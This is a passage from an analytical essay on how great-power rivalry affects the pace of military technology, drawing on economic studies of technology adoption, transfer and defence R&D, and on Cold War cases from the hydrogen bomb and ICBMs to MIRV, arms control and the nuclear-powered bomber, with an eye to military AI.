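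The index does not distinguish a world with two matched superpowers from one with a single dominant state. It also gives the same score whether the two superpowers are enemies or allies. By Milner and Solstad's reasoning, both concentrated worlds are less competitive than one with five major powers, so states in them would adopt technology more slowly.

They defend this with theories about two-power systems. If each superpower reliably protects its allies, other states can predict what will happen in a crisis and have less to fear. States far behind the leading two may also see little point in trying to catch up. These arguments concern the rest of the world, so they give no reason to think that Washington and Moscow felt little pressure during the Cold War, or that Washington and Beijing feel little now.

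The Cold War fits the index's prediction better than it fits the common view that rivalry speeds things up. In one of the appendix's regressions, which controls separately for concentration, adoption was about 1.8 percentage points a year slower during the Cold War than in the other years of the data. But this estimate reflects everything that set those decades apart, including trade barriers between East and West, and the comparison years include both calm periods and world wars.

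The great powers also make up a small part of the evidence. Milner and Solstad find a coefficient of −0.267 for major powers alone and −0.345 for minor powers, and the standard error for major powers is nearly four times as large. Competition seems to affect great powers as well, but the estimate of its effect on them is much less precise.

Their measures of actual conflict avoid the two-power problem. One counts militarised disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force. A doubling of disputes worldwide is associated with adoption that is about 1.2 percentage points a year faster, compared with about 0.8 points for a doubling of wars and 0.4 points for a doubling of world military spending. The result for disputes comes closest to supporting the view that tension short of war speeds adoption. But border clashes among small states would raise the count even if relations between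 the great powers had not changed.

Milner and Solstad also find that countries respond more strongly to their neighbours' adoption of technology when power is less concentrated. This resembles action and reaction between rivals, although a country might copy its neighbour's railways for commercial reasons.

When a few states hold most of the power, they can more easily agree to keep technology from everyone else. Milner and Solstad cite research showing that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way to limit the spread of nuclear technology. They expect such restrictions to matter most for cutting-edge technology, such as the machines used to make chips, and for systems like missile guidance, and they accept that their theory may apply less well in these cases. This limit bears directly on advanced military AI, which is more like these technologies than like tractors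 and telephones.

### When insecurity leads states to withhold technology

In *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study the opposite effect of insecurity. In their model, a technologically leading country decides whether to share a technology that has both civil and military uses with a laggard. Sharing it would let the laggard produce more civilian goods and more weapons. Each country then divides its resources between the two. If peace holds, each country keeps its own goods. If peace breaks down, they fight over their combined output, and each gets a share equal to its share of the weapons.

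When peace is certain, nobody arms and the leader has no reason to refuse to share technology. When peace is uncertain, sharing makes the laggard more productive, so there is more to win in a conflict. It also makes the laggard better armed, so the leader must spend more on weapons and may win a smaller share. A very backward laggard devotes everything it has to weapons and would use any improvement to make more of them, so the leader loses by sharing. Once the laggard is advanced enough to make civilian goods as well, the leader gains from further improvement.

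For two countries with equal resources, the model's equations give the follower's technology level, as a percentage of the leader's, below which the leader refuses to share.

| Chance of peace | Level the laggard would reach with the shared technology | Leader refuses if the laggard starts below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 50 percent | 100 | 5 |
| 0 | 60 | 22.5 |

The leader is more likely to share technology when the chance of peace is better, and less likely to share it with a lagging country that cannot make full use of it. Camacho and colleagues call the result a "low-technology trap", because the countries the leader keeps behind are those already furthest behind.

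The thresholds are surprisingly low. In the first row, a laggard at half the leader's level would receive the technology even though conflict is certain. American policy towards China on advanced chips is very different. One reason may be that the model covers a single period, so the leader ignores the risk of facing a stronger rival ten years later. Camacho and colleagues also note that the leader can lose from any improvement in the laggard's technology if extra skilled labour adds less and less to civilian output. That variant fits two nearly equal powers better.

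They test the theory with patents that inventors from one country obtained in another between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. The method, which comes from research on trade, controls for lasting features of each pair of countries and for anything that affected all of a country's incoming or outgoing patents in a given year. It then estimates how patent flows between two countries differ when sanctions are in place.

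On average, sanctions are associated with only about 3 percent fewer patents, with a margin of error from 9 percent fewer to 4 percent more. Support for the theory comes from a narrower comparison of flows from leaders (countries in the upper half of the world's patent ranking) to laggards (those in the lower half). Among such pairs under sanctions, a gap twice as large is associated with about 6 percent fewer patents. A laggard with twice as many patents of its own receives about 17 percent more. Camacho and colleagues take a laggard's own patents as a sign of how much technology it can absorb.

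Both results match the theory, but together they do not show that sanctions generally reduce transfers to laggards. If the leader is 10,000 patents ahead, the estimates imply that sanctions are associated with 32 percent fewer patents for a laggard that has 10 of its own, but 17 percent more for a laggard that has 100. Sanctions are unlikely to attract patents, so the increase probably has another cause, perhaps growing industries that drew in foreign firms despite the sanctions.

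The main pattern holds when Camacho and colleagues look only at trade sanctions, count the types of sanction in force, or treat the ten most inventive countries as the leaders. It weakens when they compare only the top and bottom quarters of countries, and the result for the laggard's own patents is then no longer statistically significant. The September 2025 version of their paper appeared in a working-paper series without peer review.

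The study has a more basic limit as evidence on great-power rivalry. Camacho and colleagues tried using a list of strategic rivalries in place of sanctions, but it gave them only 75 observations to identify the effects, and militarised disputes gave fewer than 30. China is also one of the ten most inventive countries in the data, so American patents in China count as a flow between two leaders and contribute little to the main result. The data end in 2018, four years before the United States sharply restricted sales of chip technology to China.

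Patents are an imperfect sign of military transfers. A patent protects an invention in a particular market, so a drop in patents may mean that firms expect fewer sales there. Patents are also public, so classified algorithms do not appear in the data. The study gives modest support to the view that hostility slows the spread of technology to weak states. It does not measure whether withholding technology slows the leading state's own research or pushes the lagging state to do more research at home.

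### How much research defence money brings in

Rivalry can also affect the pace of development by changing research budgets. According to *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), American spending on defence research fell from more than 0.8 percent of GDP in the late 1980s to 0.45 percent in 2001, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. It then rose to 0.59 percent by 2008, during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The fall fits the idea that a great-power rival raises investment, but the later rise shows that a country can increase its defence research without one.

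A foreign threat short of war can have a similar effect even when it does not come from a great power. Japan started a surveillance satellite programme after North Korean missile tests in the late 1990s and launched satellites in 2003, 2006 and 2007. The threat led to working equipment as well as a larger budget.

How much a larger budget speeds up research depends partly on how private firms respond. Crowding in means that public research money leads firms to spend more of their own money on research. This can happen if a defence contract pays for a laboratory that the firm then uses for its own projects, or if engineers learn something on a military project that makes a commercial one worthwhile. Crowding out means that public money leads firms to spend less of their own, for instance because the military project hires engineers whom other firms needed.

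Moretti and colleagues look for these effects in 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009. They compare firms' own research spending with the public research money that firms in the same industry received the year before. Governments may favour thriving industries or rescue struggling ones, which could distort the comparison, so they isolate the part of public funding that follows from changes in the national defence budget.

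They do this by predicting how much defence research money each industry should get. They multiply a country's total defence research budget by the industry's typical share, which they take from American and French data. Aerospace depends heavily on defence money and textiles hardly at all, so aerospace should gain much more when a government raises its defence research budget for political reasons. If private research in aerospace then also grows faster, defence money is a plausible cause.

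In Moretti and colleagues' preferred estimate, a 10 percent increase in public research money leads to about 5 percent more privately funded research the following year. The margin of error is wide, from about 1 to 9 percent, but even the lower end means that public money increases private research, an effect called crowding in. The estimate changes little when the United States or France is left out. For French industries alone, with more detailed data, the figure is 3.5 percent. The version published in 2025 keeps the average range of 5 to 6 percent.

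The effect is substantial in dollar terms. Moretti and colleagues calculate that about $3.0 billion of defence research in the American aerospace industry in 2002 led to another $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents for each dollar. They estimate that private research across the United States is $85 billion higher than it would be without government-funded defence research. The effect looks smaller when applied to a realistic change in budgets. If France raised its defence research to the American share of GDP, a very large increase, French private research would grow by about 10 percent.

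Events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 could bias these estimates because they also lead firms to expect future orders. A company might spend more on research because it expects to sell more aircraft, even if it receives no research money. Moretti and colleagues found that military purchases and wages, excluding research, do not predict private research spending. This suggests that expected orders are not the main explanation, though the researchers do not claim to have ruled them out.

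Higher spending does not necessarily produce more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that much of the extra money in the United States goes into higher pay, because the number of scientists and engineers responds little to a rise in funding and employers bid against one another for the same people. Pay rose most in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

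If the estimate by Moretti and colleagues were too high by that much, a 10 percent increase in public money would raise private research by 3.5 to 4 percent instead of about 5 percent. This adjustment is rough because the two studies cover different countries and periods. But Goolsbee's finding gives some real-world support to Koubi's assumption that costs rise steeply with effort. In Koubi's model, a state that spends 10 percent more gets only about 3 percent more effort.

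Goolsbee also found that wages rise at firms that get no federal money, which leaves them able to afford less research of their own. This need not contradict Moretti and colleagues, because an industry can spend more on research overall while some of its firms do less. The problem could be serious for military AI, since few people know how to build frontier models. A defence ministry that hires them away from commercial laboratories may speed up a particular military project while slowing work on the civilian models that armed forces adapt for other uses.

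Defence research money can help other countries too. Moretti and colleagues find that when one government funds more research in an industry, private research in the same industry also increases abroad, perhaps because knowledge spreads or because foreign firms work harder to keep up. American support for chemical research, for example, would raise private chemical research in Germany. The study covers OECD countries, which do not include China or Russia, so the result mostly describes countries that trade freely and are often allies. Secrecy and trade restrictions would probably reduce the spread of knowledge between rivals, but the urge to keep up might be stronger.

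Moretti and colleagues also find that the private research prompted by defence funding makes industries slightly more productive. They estimate that a one-third increase in American defence research between 2001 and 2004 raised annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points. Civilian productivity is a poor measure of military progress, since a better missile seeker may be very useful to an air force without making a car factory more productive. The study does not measure how soon weapons worked or reached the forces. It estimates the effects of investment rather than of rivalry, which is only one of several reasons why defence budgets changed.

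## What the nuclear and missile races show

During the Cold War, the United States sped up and slowed down its missile programmes several times while facing the same opponent. Historians can compare the dates of those changes with what the US government then believed about Soviet progress, which is not possible with averages across many countries. Koubi made this comparison to test the prediction that a state makes more effort when it thinks it is behind. The prediction fits American spending fairly well but fits the arrival of working missiles less well.

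### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Several American physicists responded by calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In October, a panel of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed the idea. They had moral objections, saw serious problems with the existing design, and thought that ordinary atomic bombs could meet military needs. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the US government to invite other countries to renounce the weapon.

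Rivalry with the Soviet Union outweighed advice to wait when President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead on 31 January 1950. By his advisers' accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build one and decided to proceed when told they could.

Rivalry's effect on invention is harder to judge. The hydrogen bomb design that scientists had in 1950 would not have worked, and Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller did not find a workable one until early 1951. The United States tested a device based on it in November 1952. Truman's order to pursue the bomb put more people and computers on the problem, so it probably brought the discovery forward, but nobody can say by how much.

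American restraint would probably not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had started work on one before Truman's decision. They tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the American weapon and later directed Pentagon research, came to believe the United States could have waited safely, because it would have had time to catch up if the Soviet Union had gone first. York may well be right that waiting would have been safe, but a government that took his view in 1950 would almost certainly have got the bomb later than the United States did.

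### Missiles before and after Sputnik

Long-range missiles began as a low priority. The US Air Force cancelled an early project, MX-774, in the late 1940s, and its contractor, Convair, continued the research with its own money while lobbying for new funds. According to the official history by Neufeld (1990), the Air Force gave Convair $500,000 for a six-month study in January 1951, after the Korean War had increased military budgets. The planned missile, meant to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles, became Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

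The pace changed after 1952. Trevor Gardner, a businessman who joined the Air Force secretary's office under President Eisenhower, initially supported the new administration's drive to cut spending but soon concluded that the communist threat mattered more. Neufeld lists the Korean War, intelligence reports of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles and the Soviet test of August 1953 among Gardner's reasons. In February 1954, an expert committee reported that the United States could have its first long-range missiles in five to six years if it gave them priority and accepted lower performance. The Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority that May.

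American physics also contributed to the change. The hydrogen bomb promised much lighter warheads, so a smaller and less accurate rocket would be enough. A missile proposal that had looked impractical a few years earlier was now feasible. Soviet progress made the missile seem urgent at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

Even with the highest priority, the programme did not grow steadily. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964) records frequent changes to the plans for Atlas, a second ICBM called Titan, and two shorter-range missiles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter.

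| Date | Plan |
|---|---|
| December 1955 | 120 ICBMs on three bases by January 1960 |
| November 1956 | Four Atlas and four Titan squadrons by March 1961, after a cut of four Atlas squadrons |
| August 1957 | Top priority for Atlas, lower priority for Titan, and only enough Thors and Jupiters for testing |
| November 1957 | Deployment of Thor and Jupiter, with the first units ready by December 1958 |
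| December 1957 | Nine Atlas squadrons by July 1962 |
| April 1958 | Equal priority for all four missiles |

The government made the cuts of August 1957 because defence spending was on course to exceed its $36 billion goal for 1957 by about $2.4 billion. Time's *The Squeeze* partly blamed the rising cost of missile research. The government also limited contractors' overtime. These cuts slowed the growth of the missile effort, but it remained very large. In a 1958 statement published as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force’s Ballistic Missile Program*, an official said that Air Force missiles had cost more than $1 billion a year for two years and that the programme was larger in scope than the Manhattan Project.

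That same August, the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM. American officials knew about the test but did not reverse the cuts until after 4 October, when a Soviet rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit and anyone with a radio could hear it. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had called for spending restraint that summer. After the second Sputnik in November, Time reported that he was preparing to investigate whether the administration had neglected defence. The American reaction therefore followed public alarm more closely than secret knowledge of Soviet capabilities.

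Total military spending barely reflects the U.S. response to Sputnik, because Eisenhower gave missiles a larger share of the budget without greatly increasing the total. The money available to the Defense Department rose from $41.1 billion in fiscal year 1958 to $42.1 billion in 1959, then fell to $40.2 billion in 1960.

The new money also had little visible effect on when the first ICBMs entered service. An Air Force crew first launched an Atlas in September 1959, five years and seven months after the expert committee had forecast that it would take five to six years. The plan made before Sputnik had called for four Atlas and four Titan squadrons by the end of March 1961. By then, the Air Force had three full Atlas squadrons, a launch complex in California and no Titan squadrons. The shortfall was probably due partly to new requirements, since the Air Force decided in 1958 to disperse and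 harden some of the bases. Titan might have arrived even later without the extra money, but the main result of the Sputnik scare was a larger planned force.

Thor is better evidence that a crash programme can get a weapon into service sooner. Douglas Aircraft received the contract in December 1955, and Britain's Royal Air Force took over the first squadron in June 1959, only six months after the target date. But Thor was not in service for long, because the United States withdrew its medium- and intermediate-range missiles from Europe in the early 1960s. The United States had also paid for a second missile, Jupiter, to do much the same job. *The Great Missile Hoax*, a 1957 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, complained that alarming intelligence had pushed the Pentagon into approving Jupiter without proper analysis. The magazine favoured the Air Force and its Thor, so it was not a neutral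 judge of Jupiter, which was the Army's missile.

### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many American politicians and commentators warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a "missile gap". The Gaither Committee, which advised Eisenhower on defence, recommended 600 American ICBMs. *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958), a planning document, cites this figure but also warns against taking too much money from bombers before missiles had proved reliable. Even at the height of the alarm, some planners wanted to wait for a better missile, the solid-fuelled Minuteman, which they expected in 1963. The first Minuteman squadron entered service in February 1963.

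The missile gap did not exist. The Soviet Union deployed only four of its first type of ICBM. A case study from the 1980s, *The Origin of MIRV*, puts the American advantage in strategic missiles and bombers at ten to one in the early 1960s. Soviet factories did not match the American ICBM production rate of 1960 until about 1966.

As Washington learned that it was not behind, it cancelled its long-range cruise missiles, gave up plans for a mobile medium-range missile in Europe and reduced its air defences. Koubi treats such cancellations as evidence that a state eases off when it makes that discovery. The cancellations fit that view, but Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris had also made some of the older weapons obsolete.

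The larger programmes did not shrink. In March 1961, the Air Force postponed three squadrons of rail-mobile Minutemen and, on the same day, added three in fixed silos. The force eventually reached 1,000 Minutemen, far more than the Gaither Committee's figure, although the fear behind that figure had proved false. Belief in a missile gap therefore helped to justify a large force, but the discovery that there was no gap led mainly to cuts in the less promising weapons.

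### MIRV and Soviet missile defences

A similar pattern appears in the history of MIRV, a system that lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. MIRV is an obvious answer to an anti-ballistic-missile (ABM) defence, because the defender has to intercept every warhead. If the United States developed it mainly for this reason, the pace of work should have risen and fallen with the perceived strength of Soviet defences.

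In Koubi's account, early American work on multiple warheads sped up after intelligence found Soviet ABM construction near Leningrad in 1961, slowed when that construction stopped, and sped up again as evidence grew of a new system around Moscow. The largest commitments came in the autumn of 1964, when the Pentagon approved MIRV development for Minuteman and for a new submarine missile, later called Poseidon.

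The exception came in 1967. American analysts had worried that another Soviet network, the Tallinn line, could shoot down missiles, but by then most of them had concluded that it was meant to shoot down aircraft. This conclusion should have slowed MIRV, but the United States first flight-tested MIRVed missiles in August 1968, then deployed them on land in 1970 and on submarines in 1971.

Officials at the time disagreed about how much Soviet defences had motivated MIRV. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate in 1968 that MIRV had first been a way to hit more targets. Planners in 1961 and 1962 had found that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird went further in 1969, saying that MIRV was not a response to Galosh, the defensive system around Moscow, because Congress had begun paying for MIRV before American intelligence discovered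 Galosh.

*The Origin of MIRV* treats this testimony as very strong evidence against the ABM explanation. Laird's dates are weaker evidence than that, because the sites near Leningrad were discovered before Galosh. The case study also reports that in November 1963, a year before the Navy added MIRV to the design, it received permission to define a missile better able to penetrate defended cities. Concern about Soviet defences was therefore part of the programme from early on, even if it was not the original reason.

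The two purposes could coexist because different people wanted MIRV for different reasons. The military came to value it as a way to destroy more targets. An official told Congress in 1967 that ten 50-kiloton warheads could destroy ten times as many airfields as one ten-megaton warhead, but at most 1.7 times as many hardened missile silos. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to show that an ABM system would be futile and to resist the services' demands for more missiles. With MIRV, he could cover more targets without building more launchers.

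### Bureaucratic interest and technical momentum

Many scholars concluded from such histories that the Soviet Union mattered less than American institutions. Laboratories want new projects, military services want important missions, and contractors want orders. Engineers also keep making improvements that give people ideas for new weapons. On this view, rivalry is the public justification for work that would go on at roughly the same pace whatever the rival did.

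The missile programmes offer plenty of evidence that domestic interests can drive weapons development. Convair continued its research for years without a government contract. York recalled in a WGBH interview that in the early 1950s the Navy saw the Air Force taking over the whole strategic mission and looked for a way back in, which missiles on ships or submarines offered. The services' interests differed so much that a review in January 1950 produced long lists of disagreements and agreement on only two points. A country can also arm without any rival in mind. Huntington's example is the US Navy, whose expansion in the 1880s and 1890s apparently had nothing to do with the actions of any other power.

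York made the strongest technical argument in a 1972 study of MIRV. The mechanism that releases MIRV warheads one by one was closely related to Transtage, an upper rocket stage that engineers developed separately to launch several satellites. Several projects with different purposes were working towards the same capability and exchanging people and ideas. If an official had stopped one, York thought, the others would have got round the obstacle. He concluded that the United States would have had MIRVs by the beginning of the 1970s in any case.

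Ted Greenwood's history *Making the MIRV* (1975) gives politics a larger role. Greenwood found that MIRV succeeded partly because many groups could support it for their own reasons, amid great uncertainty about Soviet plans. A programme with such broad support can survive the loss of any one justification, which helps to explain what happened in 1967. Harvey Brooks's *The Military Innovation System and the Qualitative Arms Race* (1975) uses the phrase "innovation system", which captures the shared idea that new weapons come from a standing network of organisations as well as from individual threats.

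The events of 1972 support this explanation even better than those of 1967. A treaty that year limited Soviet missile defences so tightly that the United States no longer needed MIRVs to overcome them. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who recalled of MIRVs that Washington "did not really consider giving them up".

But York's version goes too far. *The Origin of MIRV* points out that building a capability and deciding to deploy it are separate steps, which York conflated, and concludes that "technology supplies the means, not the reasons." In the early 1960s, Soviet Venus probes showed a rudimentary ability, roughly comparable to Transtage, to eject a second vehicle from a satellite in orbit, but no Soviet MIRV entered service until the mid-1970s.

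American politicians also stopped related work when they wanted to. Laird asked for money in 1969 to make Poseidon much more accurate, then withdrew the request under pressure from the Senate. Congress also removed the money from the next budget. The Air Force converted only 550 of its 1,000 Minutemen to carry MIRVs.

Some of the details fit the theory of bureaucratic interest poorly as well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff at first preferred one large warhead per missile, and civilians reportedly had to persuade them that several smaller ones were better. Service interests can also hold a weapon back. According to Garwin, the Air Force repeatedly cancelled the air-launched cruise missile because it threatened the case for a new bomber.

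Neither explanation accounts for the whole MIRV record. Soviet ABM construction helps explain the changes of pace up to 1964, when the programme was small and officials could still choose among several designs. Institutional support better explains why good news had no effect in 1967 and 1972, when the missiles were close to deployment or already in service. This suggests that news about a rival affects the speed of a military programme most in its early stages.

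The bureaucratic explanation also depends, in a sense, on rivalry. Planners had more targets than their missiles could cover because they were preparing for a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Without that rivalry, the services might still have competed for money, but they would have had little reason to ask for thousands of separately aimed warheads. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, accepts Albert Wohlstetter's objection that the phrase "arms race" "misleads as much as it informs" about the two superpowers, but he also describes each side as almost desperately attentive to the other's weapons programmes. Rivalry could sustain intense effort even when individual decisions were not responses to specific Soviet moves.

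### Evangelista's comparison of the two superpowers

American institutions cannot explain the Soviet half of the race. Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* uses memoirs, declassified intelligence and Nikita Khrushchev's taped reminiscences to compare how the two countries decided on new nuclear weapons. In the United States, the push usually came "from the bottom", from researchers in companies and government laboratories and from military officers. In the Soviet Union, it came "from the top", as leaders responded to foreign developments.

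Small nuclear weapons for the battlefield are one of the cases in Evangelista (1989), *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited*. The US Army did not demand them at first. Evangelista notes that a course on atomic warfare at the Army's staff college in 1947 and 1948 gave no sign that nuclear weapons would support ground troops. Scientists, including Oppenheimer, and a few officers promoted the idea over the next few years. Such advocates can wait for a crisis that makes leaders receptive, and the Korean War provided one. The Soviet leadership mounted its own major effort after the Americans had begun to deploy these weapons.

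Evangelista attributes the difference to how the two countries organised research. American researchers could take an idea to several services, to Congress or to the press. *How technology fuels the arms race* describes Soviet military research as centralised, secretive and divided into compartments, which discouraged invention but let leaders concentrate resources once they decided to copy or counter an American weapon. Evangelista adds that Soviet industry was better suited to mass-producing simple designs than to pioneering complex ones.

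If this is right, the two sides sped each other up in different ways. American inventions gave Soviet leaders a reason to start programmes that might not have emerged from their own system. Soviet actions more often helped Americans get money and approval for ideas they already had. Convair's engineers, for example, had been looking for a sponsor for their missile long before reports of Soviet progress helped Atlas gain top priority. Without a rival, the Soviet Union might have lost much of its direction in military research, while the United States might have had similar ideas but deployed fewer of them.

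Soviet work on MIRV also shows the slow start and later concentrated effort that one would expect from a centralised system. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs on land-based missiles in about 1975, five years after the United States, and on submarines in 1978, seven years after. American analysts had expected the first Soviet MIRVs in 1971. They then underestimated how fast Soviet engineers would improve the missiles' accuracy after 1977.

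The ICBM doesn't fit neatly into a simple version of Evangelista's argument, because the Soviet Union tested one first. It may still have been a reaction ordered from above, since Soviet leaders could regard it as a response to American bombers and overseas bases. But a state that reacts to one weapon by building a different one can take the lead. The Soviet ICBM of 1957 alarmed Washington far more than a copy of an American bomber could have.

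### When rivalry produced limits

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis by ten months. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, mainly because radioactive fallout had alarmed people around the world. They did not ban underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections each would allow on its own territory to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a nuclear test.

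Weapons research therefore continued underground. To win support from the US military and the Senate, President Kennedy promised vigorous underground testing and strong weapons laboratories. Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The ban made some research harder by blocking atmospheric tests, such as those of how nuclear explosions would blind an ABM system's radars, but it did not slow nuclear development as a whole very much.

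Limits on missile defence took longer. In September 1967, McNamara argued that if the United States built a large ABM system, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to cancel the advantage, leaving both countries where they had started after spending a fortune. This is the classic action-reaction argument for restraint. Yet, as Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006) recounts, McNamara then distinguished a defence against the Soviet Union from other kinds of ABM system and announced that the United States would build a small one against China. President Johnson's administration had faced strong pressure to deploy some kind of defence.

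Critics doubt that restraint by one side brings restraint by the other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) objects that this theory treats America's opponents as harmless parts of a process that Washington controls. Missile counts give the objection some support. The United States stopped at 1,054 ICBMs in 1967, but the Soviet Union passed that total around 1970 and had about 1,600 built or under construction by 1972. However, the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) instead of building more missiles, so the counts are not a clean test.

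The ABM Treaty of May 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defensive sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty also prohibited both countries from developing or testing ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The American system, Safeguard, became fully operational in North Dakota in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

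Several conditions made this agreement easier than most. Both countries had worked on missile defence long enough to know that it was expensive and that an attacker could overwhelm it. Neither would give up a large advantage by stopping. Satellites could detect the enormous radars that a nationwide defence would need, so the treaty did not require inspectors.

MIRV met none of these conditions, because the United States was ahead, the missiles worked, and satellites could not count the warheads inside a nose cone. In the arms talks of 1970, Washington proposed banning testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory. This ban would have left the Soviet Union without a tested system. Moscow proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing, which would have let it catch up. Each rejected the other's plan. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of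 missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries could keep adding warheads. The American submarine fleet alone eventually carried more than 5,000.

In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's 1958 essay on arms races, and its editors classified how his twelve completed races had ended. Five led to war after an average of about five years, three ended in arms control after about eleven, and four petered out after about twenty. All three that ended in arms control were naval races, in which states could count one another's ships. Twelve cases are too few to establish a rule, but the Cold War treaties also worked best on things the other side could see.

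Research on missile defence outlasted the systems the treaty limited. The treaty did not prohibit laboratory work, and funding eventually rose again. An investment report from March 1982, which Evangelista cites, described missile defence as a major national priority whose budget had grown by 57 percent in a year and would double in the next. President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative a year later.

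## Large programmes with uncertain payoffs

The missiles of the 1950s and 1960s were hard to build, but most engineers expected them to work. Other Cold War projects depended on inventions that nobody could be sure of making. These projects resemble the more ambitious kinds of military AI, such as software that would direct a battle, because a ministry could fund such software for years without knowing whether it was possible. Rivalry might lead governments to start more of these projects and to take longer to abandon the ones that fail.

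### The nuclear-powered bomber

In the early Cold War, American bombers needed foreign bases or refuelling in the air to reach most Soviet targets. A nuclear-powered bomber could have left a base deep inside the United States, approached its target by a roundabout route and flown home without refuelling. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission worked on the idea from 1946 to 1961. The programme cost $1,040 million, according to *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) by GAO, Congress's auditor. No aircraft ever flew on nuclear power, and the contractors never built a prototype.

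The reactor had to run hot enough to drive jet engines, and weight was a central difficulty because the crew needed heavy shielding from the radiation. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but the expected date of the first flight kept changing. The 1952 forecast below comes from Arnold Air Force Base's *History in Two*, and the others come from GAO.

| Date of forecast | Expected first nuclear-powered flight | Years away |
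|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 1956 | 4 |
| September 1955 | Second half of 1960 | 5 |
| April 1957 | Late 1963 or 1964 | 6 to 7 |
| July 1960 | Mid-1965 | 5 |

After eight years of work, the first flight was further away than it had been at the start.

Officials changed the programme's objective repeatedly. GAO lists eight objectives between April 1952 and March 1961, shifting from basic research to an urgent weapon and back. The changes left about $17 million worth of facilities with little or no use, including an $8 million test complex in Idaho that served only for occasional storage.

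Herbert York, by then the Pentagon's research director, wrote in July 1959 that the programme had looked for short cuts to an early flight and relied on "brute force and expensive approaches". Only a small share of the money had gone into developing a high-performance reactor. Much of the rest had paid for engine machinery, buildings and experiments on how radiation affected tyres and oils, all of which would matter only once there was a reactor worth flying. If York was right, the hurry to fly slowed the development of the reactor itself.

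Some of that hurry came from rivalry. In October 1957, a congressional subcommittee told President Eisenhower that the Soviet satellite had made a nuclear aircraft more urgent, and the Air Force soon asked to put a reactor into an existing type of plane. Eisenhower refused in February 1958 because he thought an early flight would divert effort from a militarily useful aircraft. But alarm over the satellite did save the programme. Garthoff (2016), who worked for the CIA at the time, reports that supporters in Congress, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission blocked the National Security Council's initial decision to cancel it in 1958.

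The programme then lasted nearly three more years. Time put American spending on it at about $100 million a year in 1958, and a congressional committee put it at $150 million in early 1959. On those figures, the years after the reprieve may have accounted for a third or more of the total cost.

American officials had very little evidence of a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber. An intelligence estimate of November 1957 acknowledged that there was no positive sign of Soviet research on one. On 1 December 1958, the trade magazine Aviation Week ran a story headlined "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber". Eisenhower angrily denied that any intelligence supported the report. The aircraft behind the story was a conventionally powered bomber that did not fly until October 1959. Garthoff concludes that most of the article was invented to win support for the American programme.

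He also finds that American estimates of Soviet progress followed American doubts about the project more closely than they followed evidence from the Soviet Union. This complicates the usual action-reaction account, because the people who wanted the programme helped produce the information about the rival.

American tests encouraged the Soviet Union's nuclear aircraft project. Between 1955 and 1957, the US Air Force tested shielding by flying a bomber with a small reactor that did not power the plane. Soviet intelligence took one of these flights as a step towards a nuclear bomber, and Soviet work, until then a low priority, picked up. President Kennedy cancelled the American programme in March 1961. Later that year, Soviet engineers flew a reactor aboard a modified bomber, found the shielding problem too great and lost their leaders' support. Each side had put more effort into a failing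 project partly because the other was working on one too.

Soviet officials also considered exploiting American fears. In November 1961, the defence minister and the head of military intelligence proposed spreading a false story that the Soviet Union had flown a nuclear-powered aircraft. Garthoff found no sign that anyone carried out the plan.

The American programme left some useful research. Idaho National Laboratory credits the programme's reactor tests with advances in heat-resistant ceramic fuels. The Atomic Energy Commission kept a smaller programme on high-temperature reactors and materials, with a budget of about $20 million for fiscal year 1962. It told GAO that the earlier work had been very valuable to space research, though it had an interest in defending the work and admitted that nobody could calculate the savings.

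### Spaceplanes and missile defence

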